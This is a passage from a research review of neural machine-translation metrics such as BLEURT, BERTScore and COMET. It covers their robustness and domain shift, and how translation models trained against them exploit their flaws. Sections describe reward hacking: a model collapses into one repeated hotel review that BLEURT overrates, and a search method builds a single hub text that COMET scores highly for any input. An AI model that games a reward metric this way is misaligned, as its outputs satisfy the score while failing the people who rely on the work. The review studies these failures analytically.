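| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | −0.8% | +12.0% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | −0.6% | +1.0% | 250 |
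| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | −0.5% | +2.6% | 100 |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the score dropped below zero.)

The English-to-German model's BLEURT-20 score rose by 15%, although the model had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location twice and the staff twice and contains the nonsense word *hilfehilfsbereit*. For another 386, it produced the same text with one letter capitalised. The model gave one of these two outputs for more than a third of the test set.

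Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a *universal translation*, because it scores well whatever the reference is. BLEURT-20 gave the hotel review 0.87 against the reference *123*, 0.90 against the single letter *a*, and 0.83 against an English sentence about sunshine.

Optimising for BERTScore gave very different results. BERTScore itself rose by less than 1% in every translation direction, and BLEU changed by no more than 2%. COMET rose by 4.6% for English to German and 6.1% for Chinese to English. The system therefore found little to exploit in BERTScore, but it also learned little from it.

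The other metric that failed was BARTScore, which scores a text by how probable a language model finds it. Optimising it ruined the translations in five of the six directions, and the German-to-English model took to repeating the word *Mallorca!*

### Do hotel reviews explain it?

Yan and colleagues offer two causes. One is skewed training data. The English–German corpus contains many near-identical hotel reviews, which make such sentences easy for the model to produce, and they suspect that BLEURT tolerates them because its own training data come from similar corpora. The other cause is the type of metric. BLEURT gives one score to the whole sentence, with no check on individual words, so a model can drift away from the details. (They argue this point mainly for BARTScore.)

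The hotel reviews in the training corpus explain why the model settled on a hotel, but not why it collapsed. The German-to-English model trained on the same corpus and stayed stable, while the English-to-Chinese model trained on a different corpus and collapsed. BLEURT is also unlikely to have learned to favour hotel reviews from its human ratings, which are of news translations.

The type of metric doesn't fully explain the collapse either. Like BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are fine-tuned on human ratings and predict one score for a whole sentence, but optimising for them caused no collapse in any translation direction. BLEU fell by 15% with COMET and by 32% to 39% with UniTE for English to German, while the other trained metrics mostly held steady or rose. One version of UniTE uses only the candidate and the reference, like BLEURT, so access to the source text can't explain why that version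 avoided collapse.

All three bad cases translate out of English, so BLEURT-20 may score German, Chinese and Finnish less reliably than English. Yan and colleagues did not test this. They could have retrained the English-to-German model without the hotel reviews, or checked whether an English version of the review also scores highly.

The absence of a collapse is also limited evidence that a metric is sound, because minimum risk training finds only the flaws that a working translation model can reach. COMET did not collapse, but in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched directly for a single text that COMET would score highly whatever the source sentence, and found one. They computed a vector that COMET would score highly against every source and reference, converted it into text with a second model, and then replaced tokens one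 by one as long as the average score rose. The result for English to Japanese is a jumble of mostly Japanese fragments. On sentences from a later year, COMET gave the jumble 79.1 and real translations by M2M100, a small multilingual model, 71.4. The chrF scores were 2.7 for the jumble and 21.4 for the real translations.

The text produced before the token-by-token search scored only 61.3, so COMET's flaw took more deliberate work to reach than BLEURT's. Before either study, *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (Caglayan, 2020) had reported the general problem that metrics can give surprisingly high scores to the same sentence submitted for every item in a test set.

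### Keeping the training on course

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English-to-German model. The simpler one mixes the risk with the ordinary training loss, which penalises the model for each word of the reference that it finds improbable:

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{NLL}}$$

When *λ* was 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. Stopping the unmixed training before the collapse gave larger gains on those three metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore declined.

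The other remedy was to optimise two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore kept the word-based metrics roughly level and clearly raised COMET and UniTE. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised both COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%. Both combinations also eliminated the repeated sentences. Yan and colleagues measured repetition by the entropy of the outputs, which for 3,003 sentences reaches its maximum of log₂ 3003 ≈ 11.55 bits when all are different. Both combinations reached this maximum, as did the human references. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as a model that picks evenly from 96 sentences.

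Training on BLEURT and COMET together succeeded even though neither metric has a word-level check, which suggests that the training does not need one. A simpler explanation for the success is that few sentences get undeservedly high scores from both metrics. The quality of the repaired translations is less certain, because Yan and colleagues judged them only by automatic metrics. UniTE is built on the same kind of pretrained model as COMET, and their scores tend to move together, so a gain on UniTE after training on COMET is weak evidence of quality.

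Developers have since met the same problem with newer metrics in reinforcement learning, where a model samples outputs and training makes the ones with a high reward more likely. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, found that BLEU fell rapidly when the reward came only from COMET or its reference-free relative CometKiwi. Adding BLEU to the reward kept both kinds of score rising.

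*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used no references in training and scored translations directly against the source with MetricX-24. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. Adding a language check to the reward cut it to 4%, and a second check, on whether the words of the source and translation correspond, brought the length of the translations close to that of the references. In an early experiment, a very small model learned to write every translation twice, apparently because MetricX-24, which can also score with a reference, treated the second copy as a reference.

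### Raters preferred the translations that BLEU marked down

Google researchers were much more positive about BLEURT as a target. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used it for MBR decoding, with 1,000 samples per sentence from a model with 375 million parameters. Professional translators then marked the errors with the MQM method. The table shows the results for English to German. Its last column is the average error score, so lower is better.

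| Output | BLEU | BLEURT v0.2 | Errors (MQM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with sentence-level BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Decoding with either version of BLEURT led to significantly fewer errors than beam search. With v0.2, the error score fell by 18% while BLEU dropped by nearly nine points, so anyone who relied on BLEU would have rejected the better system. Major errors in which the wording didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. For German to English, BLEU fell from 33.1 to 28.4 and the error score fell from 0.35 to 0.27, though the improvement in error score was not significant.

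BLEU dropped because BLEURT often selected wordings to which the translation model gave a low probability. Metrics that match words or vectors favoured the most common wording, since it resembles most of the other samples. YiSi, the metric of this kind in the study that is most like BERTScore, made choices that differed little from the output of beam search, and for English to German the raters found more errors in them.

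BLEURT still overrated the translations it was used to choose. It scored them above the second human translation, 79.0 to 75.6, although the translators found more than four times as many errors in them, weighted by severity.

### Why BLEURT helped in one study and did damage in the other

Both studies include English to German, so the language can't explain the difference. MBR decoding uses BLEURT only to choose among translations that an unchanged model has produced for the same sentence. A good model will rarely, if ever, translate a news sentence as a hotel review. If it did, the review would probably be chosen, because it scores well against any reference. Minimum risk training changes the model, which then produces the next candidates, so small shifts towards text that BLEURT overrates can build up over thousands of steps.

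The quality of the samples therefore matters a great deal, and Freitag and colleagues tested this with a smaller model of 93 million parameters:

| Model | Decoding | BLEURT v0.2 | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Beam search | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Larger | MBR with BLEURT | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Smaller | Beam search | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Smaller | MBR with BLEURT | 70.5 | 3.55 |

With the smaller model, the BLEURT score rose slightly and the human rating fell by three quarters of a point. Yan and colleagues also used the smaller type of model, and trained it on 4.3 million sentence pairs, compared with about 57 million for the Google models, so their model was probably closer to the point where BLEURT becomes unreliable.

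Comparing the samples with one another also offers some protection. When Freitag and colleagues instead used reference-free versions of COMET to pick the best of the 1,000 samples, some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. The human rating was 4.05 with one version and 3.44 with another, both lower than for beam search.

The two studies don't contradict each other about BLEU either. Early in Yan and colleagues' training, before the collapse, the trained metrics rose and BLEU fell, as in the Google study. A moderate fall in BLEU can accompany better translations, but the collapsed model had a BLEU score of zero and a negative COMET score, and it produced the same review hundreds of times.

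The extra training of BLEURT v0.2 is a less convincing explanation. Its developers added random sentence pairs to its training data so that it would recognise very bad translations. But v0.2 closely resembles BLEURT-20, the version with the universal translation, and the two may be the same model.

### Better translation models gain less

Choosing translations by a single metric seems to have become less useful as translation models improved. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and had people mark errors in six language pairs. Choosing by a single metric, such as MetricX or COMET, did not generally beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token each time, and was sometimes significantly worse.

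Kovacs and colleagues suspect that earlier gains came from fluency and style, which newer models already do well, while accuracy suffers. In one example, a seller writes that an item hasn't been sent yet and will go out in the afternoon. MetricX and a version of COMET both picked a fluent translation that says the item is out of stock. Amrhein and Sennrich had reported the related problem that COMET is not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022).

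A combination of metrics did better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the samples by every metric that permits commercial use, including BLEURT, and kept the sample with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in these translations than in the greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues didn't have translations chosen by BLEURT alone rated, but its scores agreed with the existing ratings about as well as those of the metrics they did test, so they expected it to do no better.

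Their study also undermines the common precaution of choosing translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. Translations chosen by the reference-free version of MetricX scored higher than greedy ones on six other metrics from the MetricX and COMET families, but raters considered them worse.

### Overfitting to the metric

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured how unevenly the gains are spread. They took 256 samples per sentence from M2M100 for English to German and used each of five metrics in turn to choose among them. The table shows the change in points for four of the five metrics, compared with the same model without MBR decoding.

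| Metric used to choose | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | +7.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +3.3 | +8.0 | +0.9 |

Each metric's score rises most when that metric is used to choose the translations, a pattern that Soetedjo and colleagues call metric overfitting. Some of this is unavoidable even with a good metric, because picking the highest of 256 scores also favours translations that were overrated by chance. The effects on other metrics are more informative. Choosing by BLEURT also raised COMET and BERTScore scores, whereas choosing by BERTScore left COMET and BLEU scores unchanged.

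As a remedy, Soetedjo and colleagues adjust the table of scores used in MBR decoding, which is like the one for the late train but has 256 rows and columns. They standardise the scores, then use *singular value decomposition* to split the table into layers, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. In the first layer, every score is the product of one number for the candidate and one for the sample serving as its reference. They keep only the first one to three layers and average what remains. This reduces the effect of an isolated high score, which fits no general pattern.

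With BLEURT and a single layer, the chosen translations scored 1.0 point lower on BLEURT but 0.56 higher on BLEU, 0.11 higher on COMET and 0.07 higher on BERTScore. The average gain on the metrics other than BLEURT was statistically significant and shrank as more layers were kept. There was no gain with only four samples as references, and the method made the results slightly worse when BLEU was used to choose the translations.

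These gains are small compared with those from MBR decoding itself, and no human rated the translations. The method also targets stray scores, but a universal translation scores well against every reference, so its whole row of the table is high and the first layer would probably preserve it.

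## Do they still work on better systems and in new subject areas?

Developers keep using a metric for years after it is tested, on newer translation systems and on texts quite unlike WMT's news sentences. The BLEURT paper claims that synthetic pre-training prepares a metric for both changes, quality drift and domain shift. It supports this with a simulation of quality drift based on the WMT 2017 ratings and a test of domain shift on WebNLG, a data-to-text task.

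### Training on bad translations and testing on good ones

Sellam and colleagues imitated progress by sampling. They chose the 2017 data because its ratings are the most reliable. They divided the records into ten bins of equal size, from the worst translations (bin 1) to the best (bin 10), and kept a record from bin *B* with probability

$$p_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{B^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{(11-B)^{\alpha}}$$

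The exponent *α* is the skew factor. When it is 0, every record stays. As it rises, the training set loses more good translations and the test set loses more bad ones. The paper gives the share of the 5,344 training records that remains at each setting. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula.

| Skew factor | Training records left | Chance of keeping a record from the best tenth | Share of the training set from the worst tenth |
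|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50.7% | 32% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 30.3% | 10% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 20.4% | 3% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 11.9% | 0.1% | 84% |

At the most extreme skew, about 640 records remain for training, and only about six of them come from the better half of the data. The held-out records used to choose the final version of the model have the same skew, so nothing during training shows how well the model does on good translations.

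Agreement with raters fell for every metric as the test translations got better, even for BLEU and BERTScore, which aren't trained on ratings that could go out of date. Part of the decline therefore reflects how hard good translations are to rank.

Skewing the training set hurt BLEURT further. Without synthetic pre-training, BLEURT led BERTScore by 0.065 in tau on the full data, but fell below it at a skew of 1.0 and below sentence-level BLEU from 1.5 onwards. With pre-training, BLEURT fell behind only at 3.0. Both metrics used the same BERT-large model, so the encoder can't explain the difference between them.

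### How far the simulation resembles real progress

The training set shrinks as the skew increases. At a skew of 1.5, BLEURT trains on only a fifth of the records, and Sellam and colleagues report no control run on a random fifth. Part of the collapse may therefore come from having too few ratings. Synthetic pre-training also helps when ratings are scarce, so the experiment shows that it protects BLEURT, but not how much of that protection is against drift.

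The protection may also come partly from BERTScore, one of the signals BLEURT is trained to predict in the synthetic stage. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that can already roughly predict BERTScore, and a few hundred unrepresentative ratings would have to undo that ability before BLEURT did worse than BERTScore.

The simulation's good translations come from the same period and contest as its bad ones, and many of the good ones probably rank high because the sentence was easy to translate. Later systems write fluently almost everywhere and make rarer, subtler mistakes that resampling old translations can't reproduce.

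BLEURT-20, whose training ratings end in 2019, came fourth in WMT's overall ranking of metrics in 2022 and was still well ahead of BERTScore in 2024. These results are better evidence of durability than the simulation, but they provide little evidence about synthetic pre-training, because BLEURT's developers had dropped that stage for their multilingual models, such as BLEURT-20.

### Ranking translations that are all good

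Many machine translations now contain no errors that an annotator would mark. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* that between 19% and 63% of translations in several WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023 had a perfect MQM score. They then tested how well metrics rank translations of the same source sentence when none has a major error (all MQM scores above −5).

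The table shows their Spearman correlations (correlations between ranks) for English to German in 2023. The first two columns use repeated random samples as large as the high-quality set, so that set's smaller size can't explain the results in the last column.

| Metric | All sources together | Same source, all translations | Same source, high-quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
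| chrF | 0.227 | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| BERTScore | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.134 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.603 | 0.449 | 0.220 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted GPT-4) | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

BERTScore's correlation falls from 0.325 to 0.134, which leaves it no better than counting shared words or characters. BLEURT-20's correlation falls by half but remains higher than BERTScore's.

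Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the human scores in the last column all lie between −5 and 0, many are tied, and a disagreement over one comma can reverse the order of two translations. But GEMBA-MQM reached 0.368 on the same translations, so the human scores do contain a real ranking, which BERTScore and BLEURT mostly miss. This is consistent with Huang and Baldwin's finding that metrics penalize small changes to good translations too heavily.

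The first two columns are consistent with the suspicion that trained metrics learn which sources are hard to translate. When only translations of the same source are compared, BLEURT-20's correlation falls by a quarter and BERTScore's by about a ninth.

Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether the metrics recognise error-free translations. They put all scores on a scale up to 1 and counted 0.99 or more as recognition. Neither BLEURT nor COMET scored the error-free translations that high. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the DA ratings on which both metrics were trained, which agree poorly with MQM. A user therefore can't take any particular BLEURT score to mean that a translation has no errors.

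### Damaged copies at each level of quality

Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, found the opposite trend in more than 150,000 translations by 62 systems, taken from WMT data up to 2022. They damaged each translation in four ways chosen at random from nine, such as dropping a word, swapping two words, changing a name or adding a negation. A metric's accuracy is the share of cases in which it scores the original higher than the damaged copy. The study sorted the translations by MQM score into 250 equal-sized groups and computed the accuracy in each.

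For English to German, the accuracy of the 14 metric variants, which include BERTScore and BLEURT, rose almost linearly from the worst translations to the best. The other two language pairs, English to Russian and Chinese to English, looked similar.

This doesn't contradict the result of Agrawal and colleagues, because the comparisons are different. A missing word harms a perfect sentence much more than a garbled one, so the damage is easiest to detect in good translations. Deviyani and Diaz acknowledge this, and add that a strong system would rarely drop a word in the first place. Their test shows that the metrics are unreliable for comparing very poor translations, which matters to a team starting work on a language with little data, but it does not show that metrics can rank two good systems.

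Some of the changes meant to damage the text are also harmless. One of the nine replaces a word with a synonym. In the published example, a language model changes *John said he did not like the cake she baked* to *John mentioned he didn't enjoy the cake she made*. The test counts a metric as wrong for scoring these two sentences equally, even though it should.

BLEURT's accuracy varied much more between systems than that of any other metric. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the differences exceed what chance would produce, was 19,875 for BLEURT, 5,485 for BERTScore's F1 and 703 for COMET. Language may be the reason, because two of the three language pairs involve translating out of English, the original BLEURT handles only English, and the study does not specify which version it used.

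### References that are no longer the best translation

Better systems also make the reference a less reliable standard. In WMT's MQM campaigns, annotators mark errors in the human reference as they do in system output. Kim and colleagues found that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. For English to German in 2024, two human references ranked sixth and ninth among 19 entries.

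This is a particular problem for BERTScore, which can only treat an improvement on the reference as a loss. BLEURT could in principle reward the improvement, but it learned mostly from people who compared translations with references, so it probably has a similar tendency. (Poor references are not entirely new, either. The Chinese-to-English reference came twelfth of 16 in 2023.)

The test texts may be getting too easy as well. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, reports a human evaluation in which WMT's 2024 test set was nearly solved for languages with plenty of data. It argues that because errors on that set are now rare, differences in XCOMET scores depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words. The evidence comes from comparing one system on the 2024 and 2026 test sets, which were rated by partly different annotators on slightly different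 scales. The argument should also apply to BLEURT, because BLEURT is fine-tuned on ratings too, but the paper tested only XCOMET.

### From news to biomedical abstracts

By 2022, the organisers of the WMT metrics task believed that fine-tuned metrics could handle new subjects, calling them "not only better, but also robust to different domains". They had some grounds, since the 2022 test set included online shopping, social media and customer conversations as well as news, while the ratings collected up to 2020 were all for news.

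Zouhar and colleagues objected that WMT often reuses domains from year to year, so a fine-tuned metric may do well partly because its training and test texts are alike. To test this, they collected about 25,000 MQM judgements of translations from WMT's 2021 biomedical contest. The translations came from 21 participants and covered 11 language directions.

The original references came from bilingual abstracts on the web, which non-native speakers or translation programs may have written. Professional translators therefore wrote new references, other annotators marked the errors in these, and another group of translators corrected them. Then 46 linguists with experience in biomedical texts annotated the systems' translations, with one person rating all the translations of each document.

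The raw correlations in the two domains are hard to compare because the translations differ in quality. In the biomedical data, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in WMT's 2022 data, but the segments with errors were worse, with an average score of −7.6 instead of −4.1. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how much each metric improves on a baseline, the average tau of BLEU, chrF and TER. (TER counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference.) This assumes that these simple metrics work equally well in every domain and that a given difference in tau means the same amount of improvement everywhere.

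The table combines the taus for single segments from their appendix with the gains over the baseline. Prism uses a paraphrasing model to measure how probable the candidate is given the reference.

| Metric | WMT 2022 | Biomedical | Gain, WMT | Gain, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 | | |
| chrF | 0.151 | 0.192 | | |
| TER | 0.140 | 0.100 | | |
| Average of these three | 0.142 | 0.168 | | |
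| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | +0.074 | +0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | +0.074 | +0.074 |
| COMET, 2022, trained on DA | 0.304 | 0.269 | +0.162 | +0.101 |
| COMET, 2021, trained on DA and MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 | +0.186 | +0.081 |
| UniTE | 0.301 | 0.249 | +0.159 | +0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | +0.072 | −0.068 |

BERTScore and Prism keep most or all of their gain in the new domain, while COMET and UniTE lose between a third and more than half of theirs. Another 2021 version of COMET, trained on DA alone, scored 0.309 on WMT and 0.284 on the biomedical data. Further training on WMT's MQM ratings thus seems to have raised COMET's score by 0.019 on WMT and lowered it by 0.035 on the biomedical data.

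BLEURT matches BERTScore on the WMT data, but on biomedical text it ties with TER for the lowest tau of any metric tested. This may be due more to the choice of model than to the method. The paper doesn't give the version of BLEURT, and five of the 11 biomedical directions are out of English, as are two of the three WMT ones. BLEURT-20 had a clear lead over BERTScore in other tests on WMT data, such as that of Agrawal and colleagues, so the tie here suggests that the paper used an English-only model. If so, BLEURT-20 would not necessarily fall as far on biomedical text.

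### The baseline matters

The simple metrics do not seem to work equally well in every domain. BLEU's tau was more than 50% higher on the biomedical text than on WMT, while TER's was more than 25% lower. The next table shows how far BERTScore and COMET lead each of the three metrics when that metric is the only baseline.

| Baseline | BERTScore's lead, WMT → biomedical | COMET's lead (2022), WMT → biomedical |
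|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.082 → 0.014 | 0.170 → 0.056 |
| chrF | 0.065 → 0.035 | 0.153 → 0.077 |
| TER | 0.076 → 0.127 | 0.164 → 0.169 |

BERTScore's lead over BLEU shrinks by an even larger share than COMET's does, while COMET's lead over TER does not shrink at all. The stability of BERTScore's gain therefore depends on averaging three metrics that moved in different directions.

The raw figures support the main claim even without a baseline. All seven fine-tuned metrics in the study had a lower tau on biomedical text than on WMT data, while BERTScore and both versions of Prism had a higher one. COMET's tau was 0.088 higher than BERTScore's on WMT data and 0.042 higher on biomedical text.

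But training on ratings may not be the only cause. GEMBA, which is not fine-tuned on ratings, fell from 0.280 to 0.159. Zouhar and colleagues could not explain this because the model's training data are not public. The model may have been trained on WMT data, or the biomedical test may be hard for large models in general.

It is also unclear what makes biomedical text so different. Zouhar and colleagues measured the distance between domains by how much their English vocabularies overlapped. On average, biomedical text overlapped less with the four WMT domains than those domains did with one another. But its overlap with news, the main source of training ratings, was 0.359, slightly higher than the 0.349 for online shopping. If fine-tuned metrics worked adequately on online shopping text in 2022, unfamiliar words alone can't explain why they work worse on biomedical text. The biomedical data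 also had a different mix of errors, with far more fluency errors and far fewer accuracy errors.

### A better encoder helped BERTScore but not COMET

COMET's weakness could come from its encoder or from fine-tuning that encoder on ratings. BERTScore and COMET can both use XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, so Zouhar and colleagues could change the encoder and observe the effect on each metric. They trained the encoder further on text without ratings, using news commentary for the WMT domain and medical texts for the biomedical domain. The medical texts included millions of parallel sentences and a large collection of papers on COVID-19.

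In both domains, the encoder became better at predicting missing words and BERTScore agreed better with the annotators, but COMET did not improve. Better vectors improve BERTScore's similarities directly. COMET's scores also depend on what it learned from ratings, and more medical text does not change those ratings.

Another experiment varied how much COMET was trained on ratings. After the first pass over the DA ratings, its tau was already lower on biomedical text (0.282) than on WMT data (0.324), and further passes changed neither figure much. This suggests that COMET had not first learned to judge medical text and then forgotten it, since its biomedical tau would then have peaked early and collapsed.

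### What a thousand ratings can repair

In the same study, the fine-tuned metric COMET was still the best on biomedical text in absolute terms, with a tau of 0.284 for its best version against 0.227 for BERTScore. On this evidence, COMET is a better choice than BERTScore for a user who needs one metric for medical translations and has no ratings.

When Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 biomedical judgements to COMET's training, its tau rose from 0.287 to 0.313. With 6,000 it reached 0.328, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from the first thousand. COMET's design can therefore handle biomedical text, but its training data lacks suitable ratings. Zouhar and colleagues did not try this with BLEURT, but BLEURT's developers had similar success when they added ratings from another task.

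The study has one unseen domain because collecting a second would have cost too much. It also examines only single segments, not whole systems, because most language directions had too few systems to compare. The two domains differ in more than their subject, since their translations came from different systems and years and were annotated by different people.

### Later tests in other domains

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences. The same six translation systems translated news and two kinds of technical text, one of them chemical, in three language pairs. Within each pair, the same annotators marked errors in all three domains, for 18,800 annotations in total. The metrics seemed robust at first, with segment-level agreement with a human of up to 0.69, but this largely disappeared once the study accounted for noise in the human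 ratings.

Noise in human scores can hide a metric's weakness. Suppose that each annotator's scores correlate at 0.8 with the true quality, and that a metric's scores do too. If their errors are independent, two annotators' scores correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so do the metric's and an annotator's, so the metric looks as good as a person. But averaging the scores of many annotators cancels out their individual errors. Two such averages correlate almost perfectly with each other, while the metric correlates with them at only about 0.8.

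Schmidt and colleagues found that averaging annotations raised the agreement among humans by up to 0.11. In the chemical domain, the metrics' agreement with people was between 0.78 and 0.83, while people agreed with one another at 0.96. They recommend comparing a metric with the agreement among annotators in the same domain, rather than with the metric's own correlation in other domains.

This supports the view that unfamiliar subjects are difficult for metrics, and the design is cleaner than the biomedical study's. But the main comparison is between metrics and people, so it doesn't settle whether a matching metric such as BERTScore holds up better than a fine-tuned one.

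Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, found the gap again in localisation, which covers texts such as interface labels and product documentation. They tested the reference-free COMETKiwi and a prompted language model. Both were much worse at choosing the better of two translations there than on WMT's 2024 data. In one example, a sentence ended in a blank for the reader to fill in. COMETKiwi scored the correct translation 78.89 and a version that wrongly filled in the blank 84.20.

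The comparison doesn't separate the effect of domain from the effect of difficulty. Each pair in the localisation data consists of a machine translation and a human editor's corrected version of it, so the two can be nearly identical. WMT's pairs come from different systems and probably differ more.

Hämmerl and colleagues narrowed the gap without collecting any human ratings. They used 5,000 pairs of edited and unedited translations, and 10,000 translations with an artificial score, mostly the chrF++ similarity to the edited version. A company that corrects its machine translations already has such data. The same approach should work for BLEURT, although the edited version could not then also serve as an independent reference.

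Informal writing also causes problems for metrics. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested translations that models had adapted to a stated audience and purpose. Language-model judges rated the adapted versions higher, but XCOMET scored them lower in all five languages, by 0.014 to 0.049. The judges and the metric disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases for conversations and social media, and in about 10% for more formal text. The study connects this with the findings of Zouhar and colleagues. But scores from chrF++, which has no training data, also fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points, and some of the references were rather formal, so part of the problem must lie in the references. That would affect BERTScore as well.

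*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tests both BERTScore and BLEURT on text far from news. Three language models translated ten passages from each of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen, and experts scored the 60 translations with MQM. All the automatic metrics gave significantly lower scores to one of the two works, and BLEU fell by almost half. The experts also found some very bad translations in that work. Without those passages, their scores for the two works were close, but the gap in the automatic scores remained. The gap may have come from technical vocabulary that can be translated in several acceptable ways. With 60 translations and two works, this is only a guess, but it is a reason not to compare average scores between texts on different subjects.

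## Do they work for other tasks and other languages?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from translation, where a good candidate should express everything in the reference and nothing more. In other tasks, good outputs can differ more. Two good captions may describe different details of the same photograph, and two good summaries of an article may have few sentences in common. BERTScore and BLEURT compare the candidate only with the reference, so their scores measure quality less well in tasks where good outputs vary more.

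### Image captions: recall works, F1 doesn't

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on twelve systems from the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, a contest in describing photographs. Each image had about five human captions as references. A system's human score was the share of its captions that judges rated at least as good as a human's.

| Metric | Correlation with the judges (Pearson's *r*, 12 systems) |
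|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |
| BLEU | −0.019 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.090 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
| SPICE (designed for captions) | 0.759 |
| CharacTER | 0.800 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| BERTScore recall with idf | 0.917 |
| LEIC (trained on COCO, also uses the image) | 0.939 |

If the reference is *a dog on a beach* and a system writes *a brown dog running along a sunny beach*, recall stays high because every word of the reference has a good match. Precision falls because *brown*, *running* and *sunny* have no counterpart in the reference, even if all three are true of the photograph. The better systems probably wrote more detailed captions, which would explain why precision had no useful relation to the judges' scores. But recall would hardly penalise a caption for adding a cat that isn't in the photograph.

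With only twelve systems, the 95% confidence interval for recall's 0.888 runs from about 0.64 to 0.97. Recall's lead over the character-edit metric CharacTER may therefore be chance, but its lead over precision is too large for that. The bigger problem for users is that F1, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for translation, did badly, and only human judgments revealed this. A developer with a new task and no human ratings cannot know which of BERTScore's three numbers to trust.

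### Text compression: two numbers for two qualities

In text compression, a system shortens a sentence or a short paragraph. Zhang and colleagues used a Microsoft dataset in which people rated how well each shortened text kept the original's meaning and how grammatical it was.

| Metric | Meaning | Grammar | Average of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore recall | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
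| BERTScore F1 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Best earlier metrics on this dataset | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Recall follows the ratings of meaning because omissions lower it. Precision follows the ratings of grammar, probably because leftover fragments have no good match in a well-formed reference. F1 agrees best with the average of the two ratings. BERTScore has an advantage over BLEURT here because it reports precision and recall separately, while BLEURT returns one number that mixes meaning and grammar.

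### Data-to-text: how many ratings BLEURT needs

WebNLG was a 2017 contest in which systems turned one to five facts about a building, a city or an artist into English text. The organisers published ratings for nine systems on 223 inputs, which gives 4,677 candidate-reference pairs. Judges rated semantics, grammar and fluency, and Sellam and colleagues treated each as a separate task.

The experiments used between none and about half of the data for training and the rest for testing. In some runs the test systems were new to the model, and in others the test inputs were new. The baselines were BLEU, TER, METEOR and BERTScore, with BERTScore using the same BERT-large model that BLEURT starts from.

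| Training before the WebNLG ratings | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| None beyond BERT's own | About a third of the data (roughly 1,560 records) to beat the baselines on most tasks. It still lagged on semantics for new systems |
| Synthetic pre-training | 836 records (18%) to be competitive |
| Synthetic pre-training and WMT ratings from 2016 to 2018 | No WebNLG ratings to do about as well as BERTScore |

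Both earlier stages reduce the number of new ratings needed. But with no WebNLG ratings, BLEURT only matched BERTScore, so a team with no ratings for its own task gains little by choosing BLEURT. BLEURT becomes worth considering once the team can collect several hundred ratings.

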